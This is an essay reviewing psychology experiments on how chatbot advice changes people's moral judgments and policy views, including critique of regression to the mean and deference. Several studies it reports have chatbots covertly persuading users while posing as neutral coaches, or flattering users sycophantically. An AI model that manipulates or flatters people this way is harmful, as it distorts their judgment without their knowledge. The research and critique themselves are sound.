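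Separating sensitivity to norms from a preference for inaction can change a study's results. Gawronski and Ng report that people are less sensitive to norms but more inclined towards inaction when asked what they would do than when asked what is acceptable. These two differences would cancel out in D, so a researcher using process dissociation would wrongly conclude that which question people were asked made no difference. We likewise can't tell from Lyu's results how much the rule chatbot strengthened people's respect for a norm and how much it just made them wary of acting.

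People in the chatbot groups also had to think about each dilemma for longer than the control group did, which could have raised D by itself but probably explains little of what Lyu and colleagues found. In three experiments without chatbots, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, used the CNI model and found that thinking about reasons increased sensitivity to norms by between d = 0.36 and d = 0.54, compared with going with a gut feeling. Some of their dilemmas have the same structure as Lyu's. Judging by the average answers to these, thinking about reasons raised D by only 0.03 to 0.05 on its original scale from 0 to 1. In the German survey, one standard deviation of D was 0.33.

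The CNI model also has weaknesses. Participants do not always agree with researchers about which versions involve a norm or a net benefit, though the model's defenders reply that it describes patterns of answers and is not meant to describe conscious thoughts. The model cannot produce a full set of estimates for someone who always follows consequences or always follows norms. Over one month, the C and N estimates were stable (correlations of 0.81 and 0.84), but the I estimate was much less stable (0.41). *CAN Algorithm* adds that the original 24 dilemmas are too few for reliable estimates of individuals, and proposes a simpler calculation for that purpose. Process dissociation needs only two equations per person, which makes it easier to follow the same people over several rounds.

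### Views on eleven policies

After the dilemmas, participants in the second experiment imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies. They rated their agreement with each one from 1 to 7, and also how likely they would be to vote for it.

Lyu and colleagues then estimated indirect effects. An indirect effect multiplies the chatbot's effect on an inclination by the link between that inclination and people's policy ratings. For agreement, the estimates were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

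| New policy | Rule chatbot, through D | Outcome chatbot, through U |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice on abortion | −0.52 [−0.88, −0.23] | 0.07 [−0.17, 0.29] |
| Mandatory vaccination | −0.44 [−0.71, −0.21] | 0.03 [−0.20, 0.25] |
| Compulsory organ donation after death | −0.43 [−0.75, −0.17] | 0.02 [−0.18, 0.24] |
| Legal, regulated prostitution | −0.32 [−0.57, −0.11] | 0.07 [−0.13, 0.29] |
| Any method of interrogating terrorists, including torture | −0.31 [−0.60, −0.10] | 0.07 [−0.14, 0.29] |
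| Government surveillance | −0.29 [−0.58, −0.07] | −0.03 [−0.22, 0.17] |
| Compulsory military service | −0.24 [−0.49, −0.03] | −0.08 [−0.27, 0.11] |
| Enforced quarantine | −0.22 [−0.45, −0.03] | 0.12 [−0.05, 0.30] |
| Legal euthanasia | −0.22 [−0.49, −0.01] | 0.10 [−0.10, 0.33] |
| Ban on private firearms | −0.22 [−0.45, −0.0003] | −0.14 [−0.42, 0.07] |
| Death penalty | −0.20 [−0.51, 0.03] | 0.12 [−0.10, 0.38] |

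The rule chatbot was linked, through D, to lower agreement with ten of the policies and a lower likelihood of voting for all eleven, although a few of these results were barely significant. There was no significant indirect effect through U on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who care about outcomes may still disagree about what a policy's outcomes would be.

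These estimates are weaker evidence than the effects on the dilemmas. Random assignment supports the first half of each indirect effect, that the rule chatbot raised D, but the second half is only a correlation between D and policy ratings. A cautious temperament may lead some people both to reject harmful acts in dilemmas and to oppose new policies. D would then correlate with opposition to the policies without causing it, and the analysis could show an indirect effect even if the chatbot changed no one's view of them. A direct comparison of the groups' average ratings would avoid this problem. The main article focuses on the indirect effects and leaves the full analysis to a supplement.

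Each of the policies would be a change, but they have no obvious political direction in common, since they include the death penalty, free choice on abortion and a ban on firearms. If the effects are real, Lyu and colleagues suggest that the rule chatbot made people reluctant to endorse an action that might be wrong, so they preferred to leave things as they were. A simpler possibility is that people who had just rejected one act after another kept saying no. On either explanation, the lower support for torture is little reassurance, because the same reluctance might lead people to oppose a ban if torture were already legal. Wording half of the policies as repeals of existing laws would have helped to show whether people were defending a moral rule or the status quo.

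Lyu and colleagues argue that the chatbots changed political views without discussing politics, but some of the dilemmas may have been about political issues. They cite Conway and Gawronski for their method, and other studies that drew on the same set of dilemmas include such cases. *Social class and moral judgment* has cases about abortion and vaccine policy, and *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* has one about torturing someone to stop a bomb. If Lyu's participants discussed these cases too, the rule chatbot had argued with them about abortion, vaccines and torture shortly before they rated policies on the same subjects. That would be a more ordinary kind of persuasion than changing a person's whole moral outlook. It cannot be the full explanation, because the estimate for organ donation is nearly as large as the one for vaccination,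 and none of the dilemmas known from those studies is about organ donation.

The outcome chatbot is more worrying for the ban on torture, since arguments for torture usually appeal to the lives it might save. Its estimated indirect effect on agreement with the torture policy was close to zero, and the interval excludes a rise of more than about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. But that estimate covers only influence through U. If the chatbot did argue that torturing a suspect is right when it stops a bomb, it could have made people more willing to accept torture without a general shift towards outcomes.

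## Everyday wrongs: talking people into stricter or more lenient judgments

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could make people judge everyday wrongs more strictly or more leniently. They recruited 53 adults at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, and showed each of them eight short descriptions of questionable behavior. In one, a manager promotes his relative despite her poor performance. In another, a judge takes on a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant.

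Participants rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral) and rated how much punishment the person deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to move the rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, and picked a direction at random if it was 5. For the other four acts, a second chatbot made small talk on topics such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

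The persuasive chatbot posed as a neutral "dialogue coach" and mostly asked questions. To make people stricter, it brought up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties of the person's role. To make them more lenient, it brought up motives, pressure, missing information and ways to put things right.

Teng and colleagues picked these eight acts because 42 people in a pilot survey gave them middling ratings and were not very sure of those ratings (average confidence ranged from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9). On Haidt's account, reasoning should move weak intuitions like these most easily. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as torture.

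### Ratings before and after

Only 26 of the 47 people who came back had rated any of the discussed acts low enough for the chatbot to argue for a stricter judgment. The main analysis covers those 26, and a second analysis covers everyone but leaves out the arguments for stricter judgments.

| | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
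| Chatbot argued for leniency (same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Small talk (same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (all 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved significantly in both directions, but neither average crossed the midpoint of 5. On average, people still condemned the acts they had condemned at first, but a little less harshly.

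The published effect sizes look too big for these averages. Teng and colleagues give a Cohen's d of 1.58 for the immediate shift towards strictness and 0.74 for the shift towards leniency among the 26. Dividing each shift by the typical spread of the ratings before and after gives roughly 0.95 and 0.45. The later ratings did not differ significantly from those just after the chat, and by the same calculation the effect in the stricter direction stays at 0.95, although Teng and colleagues say that the effects strengthened over the two weeks.

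### Regression to the mean

An unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by one closer to the average, even if what is being measured hasn't changed. This is called regression to the mean. The student with the best mark in the class probably knows the subject well but also had some luck, and is unlikely to be as lucky next time. In the same way, someone who gives the manager an 8 may give him a 7 on most days.

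The chatbot always argued for ratings closer to the middle of the scale. Regression to the mean would also lower high ratings and raise low ones, even without a chatbot, which is a serious problem for the experiment.

The small-talk averages don't show how much individual ratings drifted, because falls in high ratings can cancel rises in low ones. If one act falls from 8 to 7 and another rises from 3 to 4, the average stays at 5.5. We would therefore expect the flat line in the table whether or not the individual ratings were stable.

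A rough calculation shows how large the drift could be. If ratings have the same mean and spread both times, the expected second rating is:

overall mean + retest correlation × (first rating − overall mean)

The 47 people's first ratings averaged 6.06. With an assumed correlation of 0.7 between first and second ratings, and no persuasion at all, the two starting points would drift to:

6.06 + 0.7 × (7.49 − 6.06) ≈ 7.06

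6.06 + 0.7 × (3.19 − 6.06) ≈ 4.05

Two weeks later, the actual ratings were 6.97 and 4.67. Drift of this size would explain about four-fifths of the move towards leniency among the 26 people (just under two-thirds among all 47) and nearly three-fifths of the move towards strictness.

The 0.7 is a guess, but it is close to the 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, and the earlier measures of moral judgment they reviewed ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. At 0.66, the high ratings would drift to 7.00, and the chatbot would account for almost none of the change among the 26. At 0.82, they would drift only to 7.23, and the chatbot would account for about half. The calculation also assumes that all the acts had the same average rating, which they probably did not.

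Regression to the mean has produced false evidence of persuasion before. In *The need to control for regression to the mean*, Yu and Chen (2015) asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces twice, half an hour apart. They told the students that other people's average rating would be on the screen but invisible. The computer set these hidden ratings above or below each student's first rating, but could set them higher only when the first rating was low enough to leave room. The students' second ratings moved towards the numbers they had never seen, but the effect vanished once Yu and Chen controlled for the first ratings.

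Such effects can still be partly real. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, ran a similar task with 54 women and showed the group's supposed ratings to only half of them. Both halves moved towards those ratings, but the women who could see them moved further. Some of the apparent conformity was therefore real and some was regression toward the mean, and the same could easily be true in Hong Kong.

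### The check in the supplement

Teng and colleagues were aware of the problem. In their supplement, they split the small-talk ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below 5, and compared each group with the persuaded ratings that started on the same side.

Something about the conversations probably had an immediate effect on the ratings. Ratings changed over the five minutes when the chatbot argued, but not significantly when it made small talk. The difference was clear for strictness (p = .008), though that test seems to include only 23 people, and borderline for leniency (p = .045).

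The persuasion may not have been the cause, however. People who had just spent five minutes discussing cats and dogs could repeat the number they remembered, while people who had been discussing the manager may have judged him again from scratch, so their answers could change more even without persuasion. A chatbot that discussed the act without taking a side would have been a better control.

The check on the two-week effect is much less convincing. The supplement compares ratings just after the chat with ratings two weeks later. Among the acts that started above 5, the small-talk ratings fell over those two weeks (p = .005), while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings therefore narrowed (p = .033). Teng and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but if anything it suggests the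 opposite. If two acts both start at 7.5, the chatbot talks one down to 7.0, and the other later drifts down to 7.0 on its own, then the chatbot has made no lasting difference.

A lasting effect is more plausible in the stricter direction, where the shift was well beyond the drift calculated above. Low ratings in the small-talk group rose a little over the two weeks. The test found no significant difference between these ratings and the persuaded group's (p = .12), but it appears to include only 19 people.

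One could settle this by comparing the total change from the first rating to the last for persuaded and small-talk acts that started with similar ratings. The supplement does not report this comparison, although the team has the data. Lyu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that a chatbot's influence can last two weeks, because they assigned people to their chatbots at random, which rules out regression to the mean as the explanation.

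Teng and colleagues also suggest that persuasion by AI may outlast persuasion by people, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days. Their own experiment had no human persuader, so this comparison has little support.

### Being told that you were right

Nobody seems to have published a replication yet. The nearest larger study is about how people judge their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on sycophantic chatbots, which flatter their users and agree with them too readily. An earlier version (2025) describes two experiments in detail. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel where most outsiders thought they were in the wrong, and read an AI reply that either took their side or did not. In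 the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

People whose AI took their side rated their own behavior as more right, by about 2 points out of 7 in the imagined quarrel and about 1 point in the real one. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends.

Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned each person an AI, so regression to the mean can't explain the gap. That makes it more likely that at least part of the immediate effect in Hong Kong was real. But they measured these judgments only once, straight afterwards. They also had no group without an AI, so some of the gap could come from the less agreeable AI making people harsher on themselves. People may also be quicker to accept an excuse for their own conduct than for a stranger's.

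### Whether condemnation is easier to raise than to lower

Among the 26 people in Hong Kong, the chatbot moved ratings by 1.25 points when it pushed for strictness and by 0.39 when it pushed for leniency. This might mean that people are easier to talk into condemning something than out of it.

But the low ratings started twice as far from the overall mean as the high ones, so drift toward the mean alone would have moved them twice as far. Subtracting the estimated drift from the two-week changes leaves 0.62 points for strictness and 0.09 for leniency, or about 0.25 for leniency in the full sample. The change toward strictness is still larger, but the difference depends on a handful of people and an assumed correlation. The chatbot also argued about different acts in each direction. It argued for strictness only about acts the person had found fairly harmless, which people may not have thought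 much about before.

Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) give some reason to expect the reverse. They found a "positivity bias" in how people update moral judgments when new information changes how they see an act, and traced part of it to information about causes outside the person. This would favour leniency. However, the chatbot could offer only considerations, not new facts about the manager, and people are probably less swayed by an excuse that might be true than by one they know is true.

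A fair test would take people with the same initial opinion and randomly assign them to be argued toward a stricter or a more lenient judgment. In *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) randomized the direction of brief advice given to about 356 people facing everyday dilemmas. Opposing advice made them switch their choices more often, and altruistic choices were only marginally more stable than selfish ones. Nobody has yet run this kind of test on ratings of how wrong an act is.

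### Judging an act wrong and wanting to punish it

The chatbot had less effect on how much punishment people wanted. When it argued for strictness, punishment ratings rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then to 4.25 two weeks later, but only the later rise was significant (p = .039). When it argued for leniency, ratings fell from 6.52 to 6.35 and then to 6.23, but not significantly. A combined measure of both directions showed a small effect straight after the chat and none at follow-up. Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's influence was mostly specific to judgments of wrongness.

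The averages do not support such a sharp split. When people were argued toward stricter judgments, their punishment ratings were about 1 point higher after two weeks, more than two-thirds of the rise in their wrongness ratings. When they were argued toward leniency, punishment ratings fell a little over half as much as wrongness ratings. With 26 people, one change can easily be statistically significant while a slightly smaller one is not, and the published analysis does not test whether punishment ratings moved less than wrongness ratings.

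There are good reasons to expect some split, though. In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review research on the psychologist Fiery Cushman's theory that one mental process responds to what a person intended and believed, and another to the harm they caused. Judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the first, while judgments of punishment draw on both. A failed poisoning therefore seems about as wrong as a successful one, and a driver who accidentally injures someone may still seem to deserve some punishment.

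On this theory, someone could accept that the manager honestly believed in his relative, and so think him less wrong, but still want him punished because a better candidate lost the job. The chatbot's case for leniency relied heavily on motives and missing information, which should affect wrongness more than punishment. Its case for strictness relied more on harm and consequences, which should affect both. This roughly matches the averages, but it is a guess about which arguments mattered, and someone could check it against the team's records of every conversation.

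There are simpler explanations too. The chatbot's instructions mentioned only the immorality rating, so it may have said little about punishment. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that punishment harms the person punished and can provoke retaliation, so people may want stronger grounds before they change their minds about what someone deserves.

### Whether people noticed

Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the small-talk chatbot about equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. But "convincing" may mean something different for a conversation about a judge's conflict of interest than for one about pets, and they did not ask participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

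Noticing the flattery might not have protected people much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and their sense that it was objective (d between 0.11 and 0.18), but did not detectably change how right they felt about their own behavior. The estimates don't rule out a small benefit, up to about d = 0.2. What people say about a chatbot is evidently a poor guide to how much it has influenced them, and this applies to the "equally convincing" ratings in Hong Kong as well.

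## Whether the reasons do the work or the adviser does

Someone who comes to accept pushing the man off the footbridge after ChatGPT argues for it may have found the reasons convincing or deferred to the chatbot. Asking her can't settle which, because people are often wrong about whether a chatbot influenced them. Landes and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in Britain that varied the adviser and the reasons separately.

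Their dilemmas set self-interest against helping others. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants used a slider to indicate what someone should do, from −50 (the selfish option) to +50 (the unselfish one).

### Changing the adviser

In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all of the advice. Some participants believed it came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from Frederick Shields, an invented adviser with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read unselfish advice (p = .001, d ≈ 0.7).

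The adviser's name made no significant difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. This experiment alone is weak evidence that the name doesn't matter, because a rough interval from the published test is consistent with a difference between the two advisers' effects of up to 9 points in one direction or 13 in the other, about as much as the advice itself moved people. But Wolff also found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers in any of four studies.

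The second experiment tested whether a chatbot's track record matters. Its 490 participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with secret instructions to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked what to do about teammates who weren't pulling their weight, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the useless version's quality at −33 and the useful version's at 38 (d = 3.44). Everyone then received the sensible advice from the first experiment on their original dilemma, presented as AdviceAI's, and answered again.

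The published regression implies these average changes:

| | After unselfish advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Competent chatbot | +6.2 | −17.6 |
| Incompetent chatbot | +11.5 | −17.6 |

The two kinds of advice pulled people 24 points apart when they came from the competent chatbot (roughly d = 0.86, measured against the spread of individual changes) and 29 points apart when they came from the incompetent one. The interval for the difference runs from about 5 points less influence for the incompetent chatbot to 15 points more, so a bad record can't have reduced its influence much. Landes and colleagues chose these two dilemmas because the advice had worked on them before, so the effects are probably larger than they would be for everyday dilemmas in general.

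Participants had some reason to overlook the chatbot's record, because its last piece of advice made sense. After reading that advice, they raised their rating of the incompetent version to about zero. They seem to have judged the advice more than the adviser, but they could have done so without weighing the reasons given in it.

### Changing the reasons

In the third experiment, the competent chatbot recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants. One group read the original reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand. A second read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a restatement of the dilemma to make it equally long. The third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200.

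The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, while the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it (a difference of roughly d = 0.63). Going by the published averages, good reasons moved people about 10 points towards the selfish option, which was not significantly more than the recommendation without reasons did. Landes and colleagues conclude that the good reasons did not add to the recommendation's effect.

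That conclusion is a little too strong. Good reasons shifted answers 3 points more than no reasons did (about d = 0.13), but a rough interval runs from 1 point less to 7 points more. An extra 7 points would double the effect of the bare recommendation. The shifts were also modest. Across these two groups, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9, which is still on the uncle's side.

There is firmer evidence from the footbridge dilemma. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, removed the arguments from ChatGPT's old answers for some of their 1,269 American participants and left them in for others. The study was preregistered, and its published version is called *Justification optional*. The figures below are the shares of people who approved of pushing the man:

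| | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", no argument | 78% | 19% |

If anything, the gap between the two columns was wider without an argument. With both advisers combined, the upper end of a rough interval for how much the arguments widened the gap is about 3 percentage points. As in their earlier experiment, Krügel and colleagues excluded inattentive participants and had no group without advice.

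### Advice that seems good enough

Landes and colleagues suggest that people accept a recommendation if it seems good enough, and check it only for obvious flaws. This would explain why neither the chatbot's record nor the quality of sensible reasons made a detectable difference, while mentioning sentient laptops did. Programmers may likewise run a chatbot's code after a quick look, without working out whether it is right.

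The absurd reasons are a limited test of this idea, though. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that these reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about that result. A chatbot meant to mislead people would also be unlikely to use arguments as absurd as ones about sentient laptops. A fluent argument with a hidden mistake would be a better test of how carefully people check.

Calling this deference is also debatable. People usually defer to advisers they trust, but here trust in the adviser seemed to make no difference. Krügel and colleagues offer the related explanation that dilemmas are distressing and any advice provides an easy way out. Their participants rated advice with an argument as more plausible but were no more likely to follow it, which suggests that some of them found the advice plausible because they had followed it.

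Alternatively, people may have supplied the reasons themselves. Anyone can see the attraction of an extra $100, or of saving five lives, so people can work out most of what a bare recommendation leaves out. The restatement in the third experiment even described the online sale as "a new opportunity", which may have led some readers to think about the money and be persuaded by that. If people did supply their own reasons, reasons they had not thought of might have more effect. That would fit the finding that messages rich in information do well in political persuasion.

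However, Ng and colleagues found that thinking about reasons makes people more sensitive to moral norms, so extra thought alone should have led them to keep the promise to the uncle. The recommendation must have influenced which reasons came to mind or how much weight people gave them.

Advice might also work by reminding people of a norm they already hold. In nine sacrificial dilemmas, Wolff found that advice to follow a moral rule reliably changed choices, whereas advice to choose the better outcome had little effect. If people simply deferred to the adviser, both kinds of advice should have worked. But a reminder doesn't easily explain why selfish advice worked so well in Britain, or why so many Americans approved of pushing the man after a bare recommendation to do it. Reminders may make advice that supports a rule somewhat more effective without explaining most of advice's influence.

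An experiment could separate these explanations by telling participants afterwards that a computer had chosen the recommendation at random, then letting them answer again. People who had deferred should tend to return to their first answer, while those who had found their own reasons should not. The experiment would also need a group that reread the dilemma without any recommendation, which none of the three British experiments had.

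### Moral dumbfounding

Many people still condemn Julie and Mark after running out of reasons, which Haidt and his colleagues called moral dumbfounding. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) reported the original evidence in *Moral dumbfounding*, for which they interviewed 31 American students. At first, 20% said it was OK for Julie and Mark to sleep together. After an interviewer challenged the others' reasons, 32% said so.

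Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the students did have reasons. They asked 24 students how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and the average answer was 25 out of 100. They then interviewed 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the act. None of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their minds, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason. Yet all 21 still doubted that the act would have no bad consequences. When asked about the contradiction, most said they had felt pressure to answer as if the act were harmless.

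In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no such reason. Only 14 of 53 students both accepted that the siblings came to no harm and believed that breaking a norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Four of the 14 disapproved anyway, and after interviews only one still disapproved and couldn't resolve the inconsistency. Only these 14 could have been dumbfounded, because the other students had reasons to disapprove, so the rate of dumbfounding was 1 in 14 rather than the 1 in 53 that Royzman and colleagues reported. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about a third.

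Some people may accept that no harm occurred and still object to the risk, as they would to a drunk driver who got home safely. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) changed the siblings to first cousins and asked 238 people how likely harm had been. The more likely they thought harm had been, the more wrong they judged the act (r = 0.64). In a later experiment with similar stories, drawing attention to harm that could have happened made judgments harsher.

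Neither result fully answers Haidt, because the feeling that an act is wrong may be what leads people to expect harm. Royzman and colleagues accept that this can happen but argue that such beliefs are still genuine reasons. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, take up the same problem for moral principles. The problem matters for persuasion because someone who objects only to the risk might change her mind if a chatbot showed that the risk was negligible, but if her intuition came first, she will probably find another objection.

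### How seldom reasons change decisions

Reasons also change few people's minds in less shocking cases. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas, then showed them reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. People who saw only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than those who saw only supporting ones, but the effects were consistently small. Most people kept their first decision whatever they read, and they rated the reasons on their own side more favorably. In a later article, Stanley and others report that many people who kept their position became more confident in it after considering reasons for both sides.

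This seems to conflict with Tamura's finding that about a third of participants changed sides after ChatGPT argued against them. The difference may be that Tamura's participants knew which answer the chatbot favored, whereas a set of reasons to examine does not necessarily come with a recommendation. That would again suggest that the adviser's verdict matters, but the studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

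Reasons may have more effect when people have longer to work with them. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) found that teaching philosophy changed people's views on moral controversies. A course gives students practice in questioning their intuitions, which a single chatbot reply can't easily provide.

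### The dispute over moral deference

Most people would find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or an ethics professor says so, even if they readily defer to physicists about physics. The philosopher Alison Hills and other critics of moral deference object that the person who defers lacks understanding. Suppose a woman who promised to sell her uncle a laptop does so only because a chatbot told her to. She has done the right thing, but she hasn't grasped why her promise matters, so she is no better prepared when a friend asks her to keep a secret. Landes and colleagues review other critics' arguments that deference is inauthentic and that it deprives a community of the person's own contribution to its moral thinking.

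The best argument for deference is that a bad decision can hurt other people. A manager may have to decide whether a redundancy plan is fair to part-time staff, knowing that a colleague has judged such cases better than she has. If she relies on her own weaker judgment for the sake of her moral growth, the part-time staff bear the risk. Some supporters of artificial moral advisers, including the philosopher Eric Dietrich, argue similarly that if an AI made better moral decisions than people do, people should let it guide them.

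This argument assumes that people can tell which advisers are reliable and will defer to those. The participants in Britain followed a chatbot that had recommended interpretive dance about as readily as a competent one. In the footbridge experiment, most people agreed with whichever of two opposite recommendations they read. Even defenders of moral deference would have trouble justifying such deference. Critics should worry less if people turn out to have been supplying their own reasons.

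### Remedies for deference and for conviction

If people are deferring, the obvious remedy is for chatbots to withhold their verdicts, perhaps by asking questions or setting out both sides. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue in *Rage Against the Authority Machines* that moral advice improves people's motivation when it inspires them to act morally instead of merely telling them what to do. A second opinion might also help. When Wolff showed people conflicting advice from an AI and a human, their decisions depended on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, not on which adviser gave it.

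None of this would do much for someone convinced by a bad argument. She needs a good reply to it, or a correction if it rests on a false claim. Hiding the chatbot's verdict won't help if she can work it out from the reasons. More capable models would be more persuasive to people who weigh reasons, because their arguments would be better. For people who defer, the risk would depend more on how many of them ask for advice and which answer the model tends to give.

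Krügel and colleagues consider training chatbots to refuse moral questions, but point out that moral problems are part of so many everyday decisions that such a chatbot would be fairly useless. They recommend teaching people how chatbots work and helping them develop firmer moral views of their own. Teaching people how chatbots work may achieve little by itself, because the study's participants already considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority than the unnamed adviser (2.28 against 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6), and its advice still influenced them about as much.

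## Sacred values and the sale of kidneys

Participants in the British experiments followed advice that seemed good enough, even when it came from an adviser with a poor record. Sacred values ought to be harder to shift, because someone who refuses on principle to trade a thing for money or other ordinary goods should not be persuaded by its benefits, however large. Kidney sales look like a good test case because many people find them repellent, yet it is easy to argue that they would save lives.

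### Why people refuse to trade

*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) traces sacred values, which it calls protected values, to absolute rules about actions rather than judgments about results. If the rule is about the act, the amount of damage should not matter much, and people with protected values do tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, a pattern psychologists call quantity insensitivity. These people also tend to get angry when someone proposes a trade, or to deny that anyone ever has to make one. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) adds that people who want to protect forests often say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would make no difference to the forests.

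Quantity insensitivity may depend partly on how researchers measure it. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* (Bartels and Medin, 2007) found it with one method. With another, people with protected values paid more attention to quantity than other people did.

In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's account, people get angry because making the comparison is itself harmful. A mother who works out how much money she would accept for her child has already failed as a mother, even if she then turns the money down. Tetlock and colleagues tested this on 228 people with a story about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he has one liver for two dying boys. This is a tragic trade-off, a choice between two sacred values.

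Outrage at Robert averaged 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 when he quickly chose Johnny over the money, and 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought. But when he had to choose between the two boys, people judged him less harshly if he had agonised (3.2) than if he had decided quickly (4.4).

Conversation could therefore be a risky way to change a sacred value, because a chatbot that spends several minutes on the price of a kidney draws people into the comparison they resent. Even thinking about such trades may make people defend their values harder. In another of Tetlock's experiments, politically active students judged a list of taboo trade-offs that included the sale of body parts. Liberals and conservatives who had seen the list were keener to campaign against the sale of adoption rights than those who had not yet seen it. The trades hardly bothered the libertarians, although there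 were only 12 of them.

### How refusals soften

Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people who reject a taboo trade-off often accept it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. In an example from Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, people are more willing to sell their own organs if they hear that this is the only way to save lives.

Baron and Leshner came closer to testing an argument, although the participants had to supply it themselves. They asked 63 people about eight harmful acts, such as causing the extinction of a fish species. For each act, people said whether great enough benefits could make it acceptable or whether it was unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". Some then tried to think of a benefit that would justify the act. Among people who did this for half of the acts, the share of those acts they ruled out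 absolutely fell from 48% to 34%, while the share for the other acts stayed about the same (46% and then 47%). The researchers did not use people's first answers to decide which acts to challenge, so regression to the mean can't explain the fall.

When asked to reconsider an act they had ruled out, people thought of an exception about two-thirds of the time, and about half of those who did then withdrew their absolute refusal. But most of the exceptions traded like for like, such as losing one species to save several others. Accepting a tragic trade-off of this kind is different from agreeing to take money. The change also did not extend to acts people had not been asked to reconsider.

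Absolute refusals also weakened when the chance of harm was small, which fits Baron and Leshner's description of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". In a further experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. Even when their answers implied that no level of harm was acceptable, they approved the wheat 43% of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, compared with 8% if the chance was one in ten.

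Some evidence points the other way. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) found that describing the outcomes of environmental scenarios positively or negatively had a robust effect on people with few protected values and none on people with strong ones. But such rewording leaves the same values at stake. Calling organ sales the only way to save lives brings in a second sacred value, and refusals may soften mainly when that happens. Similarly, Dolan (2013) argues in *Unthinkable and Tragic* that in war, a taboo against a weapon can lose its hold on a decision-maker if it conflicts with another norm.

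### Money and apologies in a peace deal

Most of this research used invented cases, often with American students. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues instead surveyed people about a conflict they were living through. The participants were 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad.

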